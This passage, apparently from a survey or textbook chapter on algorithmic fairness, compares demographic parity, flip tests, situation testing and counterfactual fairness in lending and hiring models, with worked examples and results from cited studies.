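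A large earthmover distance permits a parity gap but does not force one, since a lottery has no gap however different the groups are. Dwork and colleagues show what happens when a lender wants to use the differences. Scaled to 1,000 people, their example has a minority of 100 and a majority of 900. The distance, which might reflect credit scores, divides everyone into two clusters:

| | Minority | Majority |
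|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring cluster | 90 | 90 |
| Higher-scoring cluster | 10 | 810 |

A company advertises a loan on good terms to the higher-scoring cluster and a loan on worse terms to the lower-scoring cluster. Only 10% of the minority see the better offer, compared with 90% of the majority. If the company must treat people in the same cluster alike, it can achieve demographic parity only by giving everyone the same chance of seeing the better offer, which makes the credit information useless.

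Without a parity requirement, a company that wanted to avoid minority customers could show the lower-scoring cluster a message hostile enough to drive people away. It would lose 90 of the 100 minority customers but only 90 of the 900 others. A flip test would not detect this, because the message depends on the cluster and not on the person's group.

Demographic parity also leaves room for abuse. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to justify refusing the minority later. They report that some firms, audited on how many minority candidates they interview, take less care to interview the strongest candidates. In an example by Galhotra and colleagues, a lender satisfies demographic parity by approving the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants.

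Another example in *Fairness Through Awareness* shows how a hiring rule can pass both tests and still select badly from one group. Suppose the most talented students in a minority tend to study engineering and the less talented finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer that looks for talent by hiring people with a finance background could hire from both groups at the same rate, satisfying demographic parity. Its flip rate is zero because it ignores group membership, but for the same reason it hires the best people from the majority and the weaker ones from the minority.

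For groups that differ, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring parity and keeping the Lipschitz condition only within each group. Their method matches the minority to the majority at the lowest total distance and treats each person like the people they are matched with. When income is the only attribute, matching by rank gives the lowest total distance, so the highest-earning woman is paired with the highest-earning man and so on down. The two-bar model has this structure, so the woman with the 60th-highest income gets the same decision as the man with the 60th-highest. It treats people with the same income differently by design, so it will always fail a strict flip test.

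### How much parity a tolerance can buy

Xu and Strohmer studied how far a model can move towards parity before it violates an individual criterion. They take a trained model's scores and look for the smallest correction, measured by average squared change, that gives every group the same distribution of scores. For two groups of equal size, the correction moves people at the same percentile of their groups to the average of their scores. If the median man scores 0.60 and the median woman 0.50, both end up at 0.55.

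This solution rules out some of the abuses that parity alone allows. Xu and Strohmer point out that a lender minimising the loss of accuracy has to choose carefully within every group. It can't assess men properly while picking women at random or by which side of the river they live on.

But neither the full correction nor a partial one can satisfy a Lipschitz condition measured on the original scores, unless those scores already had parity. Xu and Strohmer's proof assumes that the correction applies to every possible score in every group. At least one man and one woman then start with the same score and end with different ones, which even a very loose Lipschitz condition does not allow. Adding random noise that averages to zero does not help, because the two people's average scores still differ.

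(ε, δ)-individual fairness can accommodate the correction. Here ε is the largest difference between two original scores that still counts as similar, and δ is the largest difference allowed between their corrected scores. The full correction provably satisfies the criterion if it moves no score by more than (δ − ε)/2. Two similar scores start at most ε apart, and moving them in opposite directions adds at most twice the largest movement, so the gap stays within δ.

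If a model's original scores ignore sex, flipping a person's sex doesn't change their original score. The lender can then make the full correction if no score has to move by more than half the tolerance.

Suppose women's scores have the same spread as men's but are 0.10 lower on average, only because of differences in x. The correction subtracts 0.05 from every man's score and adds 0.05 to every woman's. A man and a woman who both scored 0.55 now score 0.50 and 0.60. The corrected model passes at a tolerance of 0.10 and fails at any smaller one. Xu and Strohmer use groups like these, with bell-shaped distributions, to show that their condition can't be relaxed in general.

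A lender with a tolerance of only 0.05 can halve the difference in average scores, from 0.10 to 0.05, by subtracting 0.025 from men's scores and adding 0.025 to women's. Xu and Strohmer prove that such partial corrections lose as little accuracy as possible for the amount of disparity they remove. In this example, each 0.01 of tolerance lets the lender remove 0.01 of the difference between the groups' averages. If the original model already used sex, the gaps it produced also count toward the tolerance. If flipping the recorded sex moved the original scores by up to 0.02, the half correction could bring the total gap to 0.07.

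The tolerance must therefore be about as large as the difference between the groups for a model to achieve full parity and still pass situation testing. A lender may be able to satisfy both if the groups differ only slightly, but if they differ a lot, a tolerance large enough to allow parity would also allow a large penalty against either group.

Small and colleagues reconcile group and individual fairness differently. They mainly study equalised odds, a group criterion that requires equal error rates, and use separate cut-offs for each group. Within a group, they make the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score, so that a slightly lower score never sharply reduces anyone's chance. But they assume that changing someone's protected attribute makes the two versions too different to count as similar. Their criterion therefore leaves out the only comparison a flip test makes. A model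 that is fair to groups and individuals in this sense can still fail a flip test badly, so a buyer who needs a model to pass one should check which people its designers counted as similar.

### Is the conflict one of principle?

Xu and Strohmer describe the dispute as one over what makes two people similar. On the relative view, two people are similar if they hold the same position within their own groups, such as the woman with the 60th-highest income among women and the man with the 60th-highest income among men. On the absolute view, they are similar if they hold the same position among all applicants. Which view is fairer depends largely on why the groups differ.

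In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns (2020) argues that individual and group criteria do not rest on opposed principles, since both can express the same egalitarian concern that people should not do worse because of circumstances for which they are not responsible. In his view, the criteria appear to conflict because researchers apply them without first saying what they think causes the unfairness in a particular setting.

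In the income example, someone who thinks the difference in income fairly measures who can repay will compare people by income and see no reason to demand parity. Someone who thinks employers underpay women may conclude that a woman in the middle band is comparable to a man in the high band. If the distance measure reflects that judgement, treating similar people similarly leads towards equal approval rates. Dwork and colleagues also say that a distance may miss potential that people have had no chance to develop, and that one could adjust the distances between groups to allow for this.

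Binns also questions whether "individual fairness" is an accurate name. In legal philosophy, individual justice means judging a case on its own merits instead of applying a generalisation. A model that gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded attributes applies a generalisation.

His argument is persuasive for individual fairness in general, where the choice of distance is open to debate. It does much less to reconcile parity with the flip test, because that test fixes the distance so that people with the same x count as alike. A lender that regards a woman on £40,000 as comparable to a man on £50,000 fails the flip test if it acts on that view.

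Part of the disagreement is also factual. If women in the middle band repay as reliably as men in the high band, a single cutoff predicts repayment poorly for women, and a lender can check this against repayment records. If those women repay less reliably because employers underpay them, people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a lender should absorb the cost.

### What the two measures find in practice

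Galhotra and colleagues used their tool, Themis, to compare the two measures on 20 models. Their group score is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of favourable decisions across groups. Their causal score is the flip rate over every person who could be described. These are some of the results where at least one score was high or the two differed:

| Model | Attribute | Group score | Causal score |
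|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed not to discriminate by sex, census data | sex | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Same decision tree | race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes designed not to discriminate by race, census data | sex | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Ordinary logistic regression, census data | race | 0.02% | 2.80% |
| Decision tree designed not to discriminate by sex, German Credit data | sex | 0.80% | 2.30% |

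The method in the top row, the clearest case, was designed to equalise the rates for men and women, and on this measure it nearly did. Themis gives every combination of attributes the same weight, so men and women have identical files on average and the group score is the net effect of the flips. A flip rate of 11.27% and a net effect of 0.52% mean that the tree, a milder version of the river model, favoured one sex for about 5.9% of possible people and the other for about 5.4%.

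Equal weighting also explains why Galhotra and colleagues could prove that the group score never exceeds the causal score. The naive Bayes classifier's group score appears to exceed its causal score by 0.7 points, but both scores are estimates from random samples. The proof does not apply to real applicants. Galhotra and colleagues note that older people may have higher incomes and more savings, so a program that uses only income and savings can approve them more often without using age.

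A difference as large as the one in the top row was unusual. In most of the more than 30 comparisons, the two scores were within a percentage point of each other, and many were close to zero. The experiment shows that a model can have matching group rates and still have a substantial flip rate, but it gives little reason to think this is usual.

The opposite pattern, a difference between groups that a flip test could not detect, appears in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of hiring algorithms in use. The study analysed about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games, made by the company pymetrics, that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that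 of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers usually rejected the rest.

With all positions pooled, the results look acceptable under the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest.

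Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because American guidelines apply the rule job by job. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's rate was below four-fifths of the highest rate and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could assess for Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. Some of those results would arise by chance in so many tests. Correcting for this left 82 positions, or 10.6%. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.3%.

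These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as each job's most favoured group, they would have advanced another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study for general readers, explains the effect of pooling with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job:

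| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 50 |
| Finance | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 |

The totals match, even though a Black applicant for a finance job is half as likely as a white one to get a recommendation. Even grouping the real positions by occupation hid most of the problem. The combined rates fell below the four-fifths threshold only in architecture and engineering, for both Black and Asian applicants. Parity across a set of decisions does not guarantee parity within any part of it, so an auditor has to decide which decisions belong together before calculating a rate. Pooling is less of a problem for a flip rate, because each person is compared with a copy of themselves applying for the same job, and changes in opposite directions do not cancel out.

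However, a flip test of race would have shown nothing here. Bommasani and colleagues describe the models as scoring features of people's gameplay. Applicants could choose to report their race separately if the employer allowed pymetrics to ask, and it was missing for about 60% of them. If race was not an input, the flip rate would have been zero for all 82 positions. A neighbourhood test that matched people on gameplay would probably also have found little, since a model will mostly give similar players similar scores.

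The gaps must therefore come from differences in how the applicants played and from how each model weighed those differences, as with the single income bar. They arose even though pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model before using it. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training included a constraint against adverse impact. One possible reason the constraint was not enough is that the people who applied for a job differed from those on whom pymetrics had checked the model.

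The missing data on race also limit the group comparison. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted, because some affected applicants did not report their race and some positions had too few who did. The gaps between groups also do not show whether a particular model was a reasonable way to choose staff. That depends on whether the games predict job performance, which the study did not measure.

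## Is it right to change the protected attribute and nothing else?

A model that never receives an applicant's sex or race passes the flip test automatically, even if it relies on proxies for them, which is a serious gap in the test. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how models learn to exploit proxies when the attribute itself is missing.

A worse problem is that the flip test can pass an unfair model and fail a fair one, as a car insurance example from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) suggests. In the example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Drivers of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer knows each driver's race and car but can't observe aggression.

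As an invented example, suppose that x = u + 2a, where x measures how strongly a driver prefers red, u is aggression, and a is 1 for drivers of that race and 0 for everyone else. Each point of aggression adds £100 to expected claims. Two drivers with the same aggression, u = 3, then have x = 5 if they belong to the group and x = 3 if they do not. If half of all drivers belong to the group and u has a variance of 1, a linear regression on x alone adds £50 to the premium per point of x, so the driver in the group pays £100 more for the same risk. A regression on both x and a gives a premium of 100(x − 2a), which is £300 for each of them.

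The first model passes the flip test because it does not take race as an input. The second model is fair but fails the test, because changing the group member's race entry while leaving x at 5 raises the price from £300 to £500. The flipped record describes a different sort of driver, since someone outside the group who likes red that much is probably more aggressive. Kusner and colleagues prove that, for linear models of this form, the model that ignores race is unfair by their definition and the one that uses it is fair.

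Giving a model the protected attribute does not always make it fair. In another example, segregated housing means that people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. A linear model that predicts arrests from both race and neighbourhood is still unfair by the same definition.

### Sex and race as social positions

The insurance example treats a driver's race and taste in cars as separate facts, with race influencing taste. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, argued in 2018 that discrimination tests are flawed because they treat race as a trait that can be separated from the rest of a person. As Álvarez and Ruggieri summarise her argument in *Mutatis Mutandis*, comparing people who differ only in skin colour misses how race affects every other aspect of their lives.

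In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop the objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The usual causal analysis draws one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which affects admission. The analyst isolates the first arrow as a flip test does, by changing the applicant's sex and holding the department fixed.

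This analysis assumes that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. In their view, the social patterns that steer men towards mathematics and women away from it are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, rather than effects of some prior trait. They compare this with being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if no Catholic had ever attended Mass or believed in the resurrection, "Catholic" would mean something else, and it would make little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from those practices. Similarly, taking a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a different substance.

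If they are right, a woman's file with the sex entry changed to "man" does not describe what she would have been as a man. Adjusting her salary or choice of subject as well does not help, because the adjustment still relies on a causal model that treats sex as separate from its effects. Their objection therefore applies to both kinds of comparison, and they extend it to the usual interpretation of tests with matched applicants. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) draws a milder conclusion, that anyone who uses such comparisons should first state what they assume a social category to be.

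Kusner and colleagues answer that "race" can be shorthand for many specific events, each of which someone could change even if nobody could change them all at once. For example, researchers who randomise the names on job applications change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Álvarez and Ruggieri agree that the all-else-equal comparison is too narrow, but they complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers nothing to replace it. This complaint is not entirely fair, because the 2020 paper proposes diagrams of what makes up a social category as a basis for debating which practices wrong its members. However, an auditor could not use the diagrams to determine whether a particular lender treated a particular woman unfairly.

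The objection is also stronger against some uses of the flip test than others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and observe what happens. A tester can likewise change only the entry for sex in a file, and if the score changes, the model has used that entry. But on their view, the tester can't call the result the effect of sex.

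### What the all-else-equal comparison isolates

*Mutatis Mutandis* illustrates the choice of comparator with an imaginary university that grants tenure solely on publication count. The university refuses tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and to Mike, who also has 12, but grants it to Vincent, who has 18. If Mike is the right comparator, the university treated Clara as it treats men. If motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent may be the right comparator, and her discrimination claim looks much stronger.

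The argument for comparing Clara with Mike is that the comparison shows what the university itself did. It leaves out how her household shared childcare, which the university did not decide. It also requires no estimate of how many more papers she would have written had she not become a mother. Vincent is her comparator only if that number is close to six, and someone who puts it at two would look for a man with 14 papers. Comparing her with Mike also addresses a question that often arises in discrimination claims, whether the decision would have been different for a man with the same record.

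On the other hand, the university chose to count only papers, and it could have allowed for time spent caring for a child. The comparison with Mike cannot test that choice, because it takes the criterion as given. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not call either comparator wrong. A tester needs Mike to check whether a decision-maker uses sex itself, and someone like Vincent to check whether its criteria pass on a disadvantage from elsewhere.

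### Constructing an adjusted comparator

Counterfactual fairness is the best-known criterion that uses an adjusted comparison. Unlike the flip test, which keeps x the same, it requires

s(x, a) = s(x*, a′),

where a′ is the other value of the protected attribute and x* is what the person's other attributes would have been if a had been a′. Usually nobody can know x* exactly, so the full definition by Kusner and colleagues compares probabilities:

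P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | x, a).

Ŷ is the prediction, and the subscript shows which value the protected attribute takes. U stands for background factors that the protected attribute does not influence, such as aggression in the insurance example. Under the formula, each possible prediction y must be equally likely in both versions, given everything known about the actual person.

Finding x* requires a causal model, which consists of an equation for each attribute showing how it depends on other attributes and on background factors. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give an example of a woman who applies for a loan with a salary of $35,000 and $7,948 in her account. (Their introduction prints the balance as $7,048, but the larger figure fits their equations better.) In their model, being a woman lowers both salary and balance, and a lower salary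 lowers the balance further. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers the background factors from the woman's actual figures. The example implies that being a woman cost her $15,796 in salary, so everything else about her corresponds to a salary of $50,796.
2. **Action** sets her sex to man and leaves the background factors alone.
3. **Prediction** runs the equations again. The comparator's salary is $50,796 and his balance is $13,852.

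About $4,739 of the extra $5,904 in his account comes from the higher salary, because each dollar of salary adds 30 cents to the balance. The remaining $1,165 is the direct effect of sex on savings.

The bank in the example approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The woman's total is $74,740 and her comparator's is $120,056, so the bank refuses both, and its model is counterfactually fair to her. If the same adjustment applies to every woman, it adds $45,316 to each total and changes the decision for those whose original totals lie between about $180,000 and the cut-off. A flip test, which changes only the protected attribute, would show no change in the decision for these women.

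An analyst can also adjust some attributes and leave others alone. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with the Berkeley case. Someone who thinks applicants chose their courses freely can hold that choice fixed and treat only the direct arrow from sex to admission as unfair. Someone who thinks women were steered away from certain courses would adjust the choice too. The flip test is the special case in which the analyst holds everything in x fixed, which amounts to accepting every indirect influence of sex as fair. An analyst who uses it is therefore still taking a position on how sex influences x, but does not have to measure that influence.

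### Pairing people without a causal model

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, look for an adjusted comparator without a causal model. Like the similarly named metric in Amazon SageMaker, their tool does not flip anyone's protected attribute. It pairs each woman with a man so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, using the earthmover method that Dwork and colleagues applied to groups. The woman with the most experience may therefore be paired with a man who has even more. For large datasets, a neural network approximates the pairing and generates the counterparts.

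The tool then makes one list of women the model would hire but whose counterparts it would reject, and another of women it would reject but whose counterparts it would hire. When the groups are the same size and the pairing is exact, the two lists are equally long if and only if the model satisfies demographic parity. Two long lists of equal length would therefore show that the model treats many women differently from their counterparts even though it satisfies parity.

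Black and colleagues tried this on an invented hiring dataset with two attributes, work experience and hair length. They examined a model produced by a method meant to equalise hiring rates for men and women. The women it favoured over their counterparts tended to have much longer hair than the women it disfavoured. This suggests that the model raised the number of women hired by favouring long hair, which disadvantaged women with short hair.

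Black and colleagues also tested a model that predicts involvement in violent crime from Chicago arrest records. They had deliberately biased it by giving heavy weight to past narcotics arrests, which are correlated with race. Although the model did not use race itself, FlipTest found 1,290 Black people whom the model rated high-risk and whose white counterparts it rated low-risk, and only four for whom the reverse was true. This imbalance is better evidence of bias than the 1,290 alone, which is about 3% of the Black people in the Chicago test. When the researchers paired two groups with identical distributions, errors in the approximation also flagged about 3% of the data in each direction, but the two counts were nearly equal.

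The pairing can't show that race caused a difference. It also depends on the choice of distance and can produce odd matches when groups differ a lot. In one part of the Chicago test, it matched some older Black people with younger white people. Black and colleagues treat the lists as a starting point for investigation, since a difference in work experience may legitimately affect hiring.

Castiglione and colleagues test for discrimination without comparators. They train a second model to predict the protected attribute from x, then check whether the small changes in x that most affect this prediction also change the score of the model under test. The test flags the person if the score changes by more than a tolerance. This method needs no causal diagram, which they say is rarely available, and it doesn't generate artificial people who might be unlike anyone in the data. But it may flag a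 model for using a legitimate qualification that is more common in one group.

### Comparing two neighbourhoods

Counterfactual situation testing combines the adjusted comparator with the neighbourhood test. It still uses the k women most like the applicant, but compares them with the k men most like her adjusted comparator. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase they credit to Kohler-Hausmann, although she rejects the kind of causal model the method relies on.

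They tried the method on 5,000 simulated applicants to the bank described above, of whom 1,712 were women. With k = 15 and a threshold of zero, the tests gave these results:

| Test | Women flagged | Share of women | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neighbourhood test | 55 | 3.2% | 44 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, without the two centres | 288 | 16.8% | 272 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with the two centres | 420 | 24.5% | 272 |
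| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 22.0% | 241 |

The "centres" are the woman herself and her adjusted comparator. Including them gives 16 people on each side.

The researchers built a bias against women into these data. Their equations reduced women's salaries by an average of $15,000 and their balances by an average of $1,200, on top of the savings women lost through lower salaries. They then gave the tests the correct causal diagram. The larger counts therefore show that the new method can find a planted disadvantage when it is given the right diagram, but not that it would be more accurate on real loans, where nobody knows the equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that testing for bias in a setting already known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy.

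Even the 55 flags from the standard test came from imperfect matches close to the cut-off, so they are not evidence that the bank used sex, which its formula leaves out. The neighbouring women's totals averaged about $224,800, just too low for a loan, and the neighbouring men's averaged about $227,900.

Adding the two centres raised the count from 288 to 420 but added no statistically significant cases. With a threshold of zero, one different decision is enough for the test to flag an applicant. In one case, the bank refused all 16 women on one side and 15 of the 16 people on the other, so a single approval caused the flag.

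The method also flagged 44 women to whom the bank's model was counterfactually fair, meaning that each woman and her comparator got the same decision. In all 44 cases, the bank had approved the comparator and everybody else on his side, so it must have approved the woman too. In one case, it had refused 12 of the 16 women on her side. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard these cases as discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses. It seems more accurate to call them a warning about women in a similar position, because the women flagged had got their loans. The method can also flag a woman when the bank refuses both her and her comparator, if he is close enough to the cut-off that some of the men near him have loans while all the women near her have been refused.

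The choice of k also matters. At k = 250, the method flagged 534 women without the centres, and the standard test flagged 204. As k grows, each neighbourhood includes more of its group, until the test compares the refusal rates of all women and all men. It then measures the demographic parity gap, which gives no information about any individual.

### Sex and race together

Alvarez and Ruggieri also used records of 21,790 American law students to simulate admission to a very selective school. They invented the admission rule, a weighted sum of grades and entrance test scores, and took the causal model from Kusner and colleagues. For race, the standard test flagged 33 non-white applicants at k = 15, and the new one flagged 256 without the centres. For sex, the figures were 77 and 78. Adjusting the comparator makes little difference when the protected attribute is only weakly linked to x in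 the causal model, and Kusner and colleagues had found that sex had little effect on grades or test scores in these data.

The researchers then tested the roughly 1,800 non-white women for two kinds of discrimination. The test for multiple discrimination flags a woman only if she shows a gap both as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person. The test for intersectional discrimination treats "non-white woman" as a single protected category and compares her with everyone else. At k = 15 and without the centres, the first test flagged eight women and the second flagged 130, including those eight.

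The refusal rates explain the difference. These are the averages for the 122 women whom only the intersectional test flagged:

| Comparison | Refused on her side | Refused on the comparator's side |
|---|---|---|
| By sex alone | 96% | 94% |
| By race alone | 93% | 23% |
| By both as one category | 93% | 1% |

These women showed a large gap by race and almost none by sex, so they did not meet the requirement of a gap on each. A rule that requires proof on every attribute can therefore miss people who fare badly, a concern legal scholars have raised about recognising only multiple discrimination.

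But the experiment does not establish that non-white women suffered a disadvantage specific to being both non-white and female. A comparison by race alone would probably have identified most of the same women. The comparison group combined non-white men, white women and white men. To isolate an effect of the combination, the researchers would need to compare non-white women with non-white men and with white women separately.

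### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

An adjusted comparison that removes every effect of sex on x might seem to give men and women the same distribution of scores, as demographic parity requires. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent, so that a simple group requirement could replace a complicated causal one.

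Half of the argument is fairly uncontroversial. Suppose the background factors U have the same distribution among men and women, and a model would make the same prediction for each person whichever sex they were. The predictions then depend only on U, so both groups get the same distribution of predictions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a version of this for the Berkeley example, assuming that no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables. Under that assumption, a gap in admission rates shows that admissions were not counterfactually fair. This makes the criterion convenient to test, but it is also a drawback, since the Berkeley gap disappeared when applicants were compared within departments.

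The other half of the argument derives counterfactual fairness from parity. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and define the background factor as its prediction. A new predictor that repeats this factor does not change when someone's sex changes, so it is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that this "trivial" construction lets them choose the causal model, and that a predictor with parity can fail to be counterfactually fair when someone else has already specified the model.

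Silva (2024) rejects this step in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva, who also co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects that calling a prediction a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is easiest to follow with test scores. Suppose a school ranks applicants by score, and men's and women's scores have the same bell-shaped distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so demographic parity holds exactly. The score that a woman who scored 2 would have received as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same people would get as women and as men. If ρ is 1, she would still have scored 2. If ρ is 0.5, her expected score as a man is 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Some women would have done worse as men and others better, but these differences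 cancel out in the group totals.

The counterexample shows that Silva is right that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. He adds that counterfactual fairness implies parity only in simple causal models, and that this implication can fail if, for example, the analyst treats some influences of sex as fair. But many published examples use such simple models, so Rosenblatt and Witter have a practical point. Anyone who demands counterfactual fairness under one of these models is also demanding demographic parity, and should be ready to defend it.

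### Relying on a causal model that nobody can fully check

No amount of data can determine ρ in Silva's example, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man. Even a perfect experiment that assigned sex at random would show only the two distributions of scores, which are the same whatever ρ is. Kusner and colleagues describe the equations behind such comparisons as "in general unfalsifiable" in their original paper. Data can rule out some causal models, but infinitely many others will fit equally well and imply different comparators for the same person.

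Rosenblatt and Witter show how much can depend on the choice. They applied two methods from the original paper to the law school data. One assumes that a hidden quality called "knowledge" affects grades and test scores. The other takes the part of each student's grades and scores that race and sex do not predict and uses it as the background factors. Each method is counterfactually fair under its own assumptions, but the two ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men in very different orders. The second method's background factors also had different distributions by race and sex, although under that method's assumptions they should not.

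Alvarez and Ruggieri respond that there may be no true causal model of human behaviour, and that the parties to a dispute should agree on a model to use. This may work when a regulator and a lender want to cooperate. In a contested case, the lender has an incentive to propose a model in which sex has little effect on income, and the applicant one in which it has a large effect. A tester can at least repeat the calculation under several plausible models. If the woman's comparator gets the loan under all of them, the result does not depend on which of them is correct.

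Even if everyone agreed on the causal model, a practical objection would remain. The applicant must repay the loan from her own $35,000 salary, not the comparator's $50,796. Silva raises the same worry about a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. The risk of failure is real even though it is unfair, and defaulting on a loan may leave the owner worse off. He suggests that lenders could first screen out extreme risks with an ordinary prediction and then rank the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. He also argues that governments and charities could cover part of the losses through public funds or tax incentives, so that the losses do not fall mainly on the borrower.

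## Can a model be made to pass, and what does that cost?

A developer can make any model pass the strict flip test by leaving out the protected attribute, because s(x, 0) and s(x, 1) are then equal. This leaves proxies in place, as the car insurance example showed. Other repairs change the model's input, its training data or the way it learns, and they differ in how much they reduce accuracy and how they affect demographic parity.

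### Changing what the model receives

One alternative is to train the model with the attribute and remove its influence afterwards. The lender runs the model twice for each applicant, once with each value, and uses the average:

s̄(x) = ½ s(x, 0) + ½ s(x, 1).

The average does not depend on a, so the score gap is again zero. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, mention an earlier text classifier that averages this way over an attribute such as the author's gender. The five loan applicants would score 0.81, 0.505, 0.655, 0.47 and 0.515. At a cut-off of 0.50, B and E would now get the loan whichever sex their files listed.

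Dropping the attribute and averaging over it can produce very different models. Suppose loan officers used to rate applicants by income and then take ten points off every woman. The file also records height, and income is unrelated to sex or height. A linear model trained on these ratings without sex will give taller applicants higher scores, because men tend to be taller. A model trained with sex will assign the whole penalty to sex and give height no weight. Averaging its scores over the two sexes then takes five points off everybody, and height still has no effect.

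With a single other attribute, the general rule is short. If the full linear model gives x a weight of b and a a weight of c, the model trained without a gives x a weight of

b + c × Cov(x, a)/Var(x),

where Cov(x, a) measures how far x and a vary together and Var(x) how much x varies. The second term is the part of the attribute's weight that moves to the proxy. Averaging leaves the weight at b.

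That is not always an improvement. In the insurance example, the fair premium was 100(x − 2a), and averaging turns it into 100(x − 1). Two equally aggressive drivers with x = 5 and x = 3 would then pay £400 and £200, a difference twice as large as under the model trained without race. The race entry had been correcting a misleading measure of aggression, and averaging removes the correction. Averaging makes more sense when the developer believes the attribute's weight comes from prejudice in past decisions.

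*FairMask* uses a second model to predict the protected attribute a from x, and gives the main model this prediction instead of the real entry. A woman who works long hours may therefore be classified as a man. Changing the real entry does not affect the main model's output, so the flip rate is zero by design. The table compares the unrepaired random forest with FairMask and with a naive method that shuffles the protected attribute at random. Accuracy is in per cent and the parity gap in percentage points.

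| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy with FairMask | Parity gap before | Parity gap with FairMask | Parity gap with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census, sex | 83 | 83 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Adult Census, race | 84 | 82 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| COMPAS, sex | 65 | 65 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| COMPAS, race | 65 | 64 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| German Credit, sex | 70 | 70 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 80 | 80 | 26 | 11 | 10 |

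FairMask lost almost no accuracy and narrowed every parity gap. But shuffling did nearly as well on parity in most rows, so the prediction step seems to add little to parity. The experiment compared FairMask with five rival methods but not with a forest trained without the attribute, an obvious comparison that would also have had a flip rate of zero.

### Relabelling people in the training data

An older approach is to correct the model's training records. In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini corrected the decisions that their neighbourhood test had flagged.

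Accuracy figures can overstate how much such a repair worsens a model's predictions, because accuracy is normally measured against the recorded outcomes. If some of those outcomes were discriminatory, a model that stops reproducing them will look less accurate.

Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2023), in *iFlipper*, turned relabelling into an optimisation problem. Their method counts a violation whenever two similar people in the training data have different outcomes, or labels. Suppose three people are all similar, and the first has a yes while the other two have a no. That makes two violations, and changing the first person's label removes both. iFlipper looks for the smallest number of changes that satisfies

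Σ Wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ m,

where yᵢ is person i's label, Wᵢⱼ is the similarity between two people, ignoring attributes such as gender and race, and m is the total violation the developer will accept. A small m makes the trained model more consistent but less accurate. At the extreme, giving everybody the same label removes every violation and leaves the model with nothing to learn. Finding the best set of changes takes too long on large datasets, so iFlipper solves an easier version of the problem and rounds the answer.

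On the Adult Census data, iFlipper lowered accuracy only from 85.5% to 85.3%, but it also raised consistency on the flip test, where gender and race are changed, only from 91.9% to 93.1%. SenSR, which trains the model to give stable predictions when sensitive information changes, reached 99.0% consistency with 83.6% accuracy. Using both methods raised consistency to 99.2% and lowered accuracy to 82.9%.

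A likely reason for iFlipper's small effect is that many of the similar pairs it reconciles already have the same gender and race. The model also still receives both attributes. SenSR's larger drop in performance is partly due to its also discouraging the model from using attributes correlated with gender and race.

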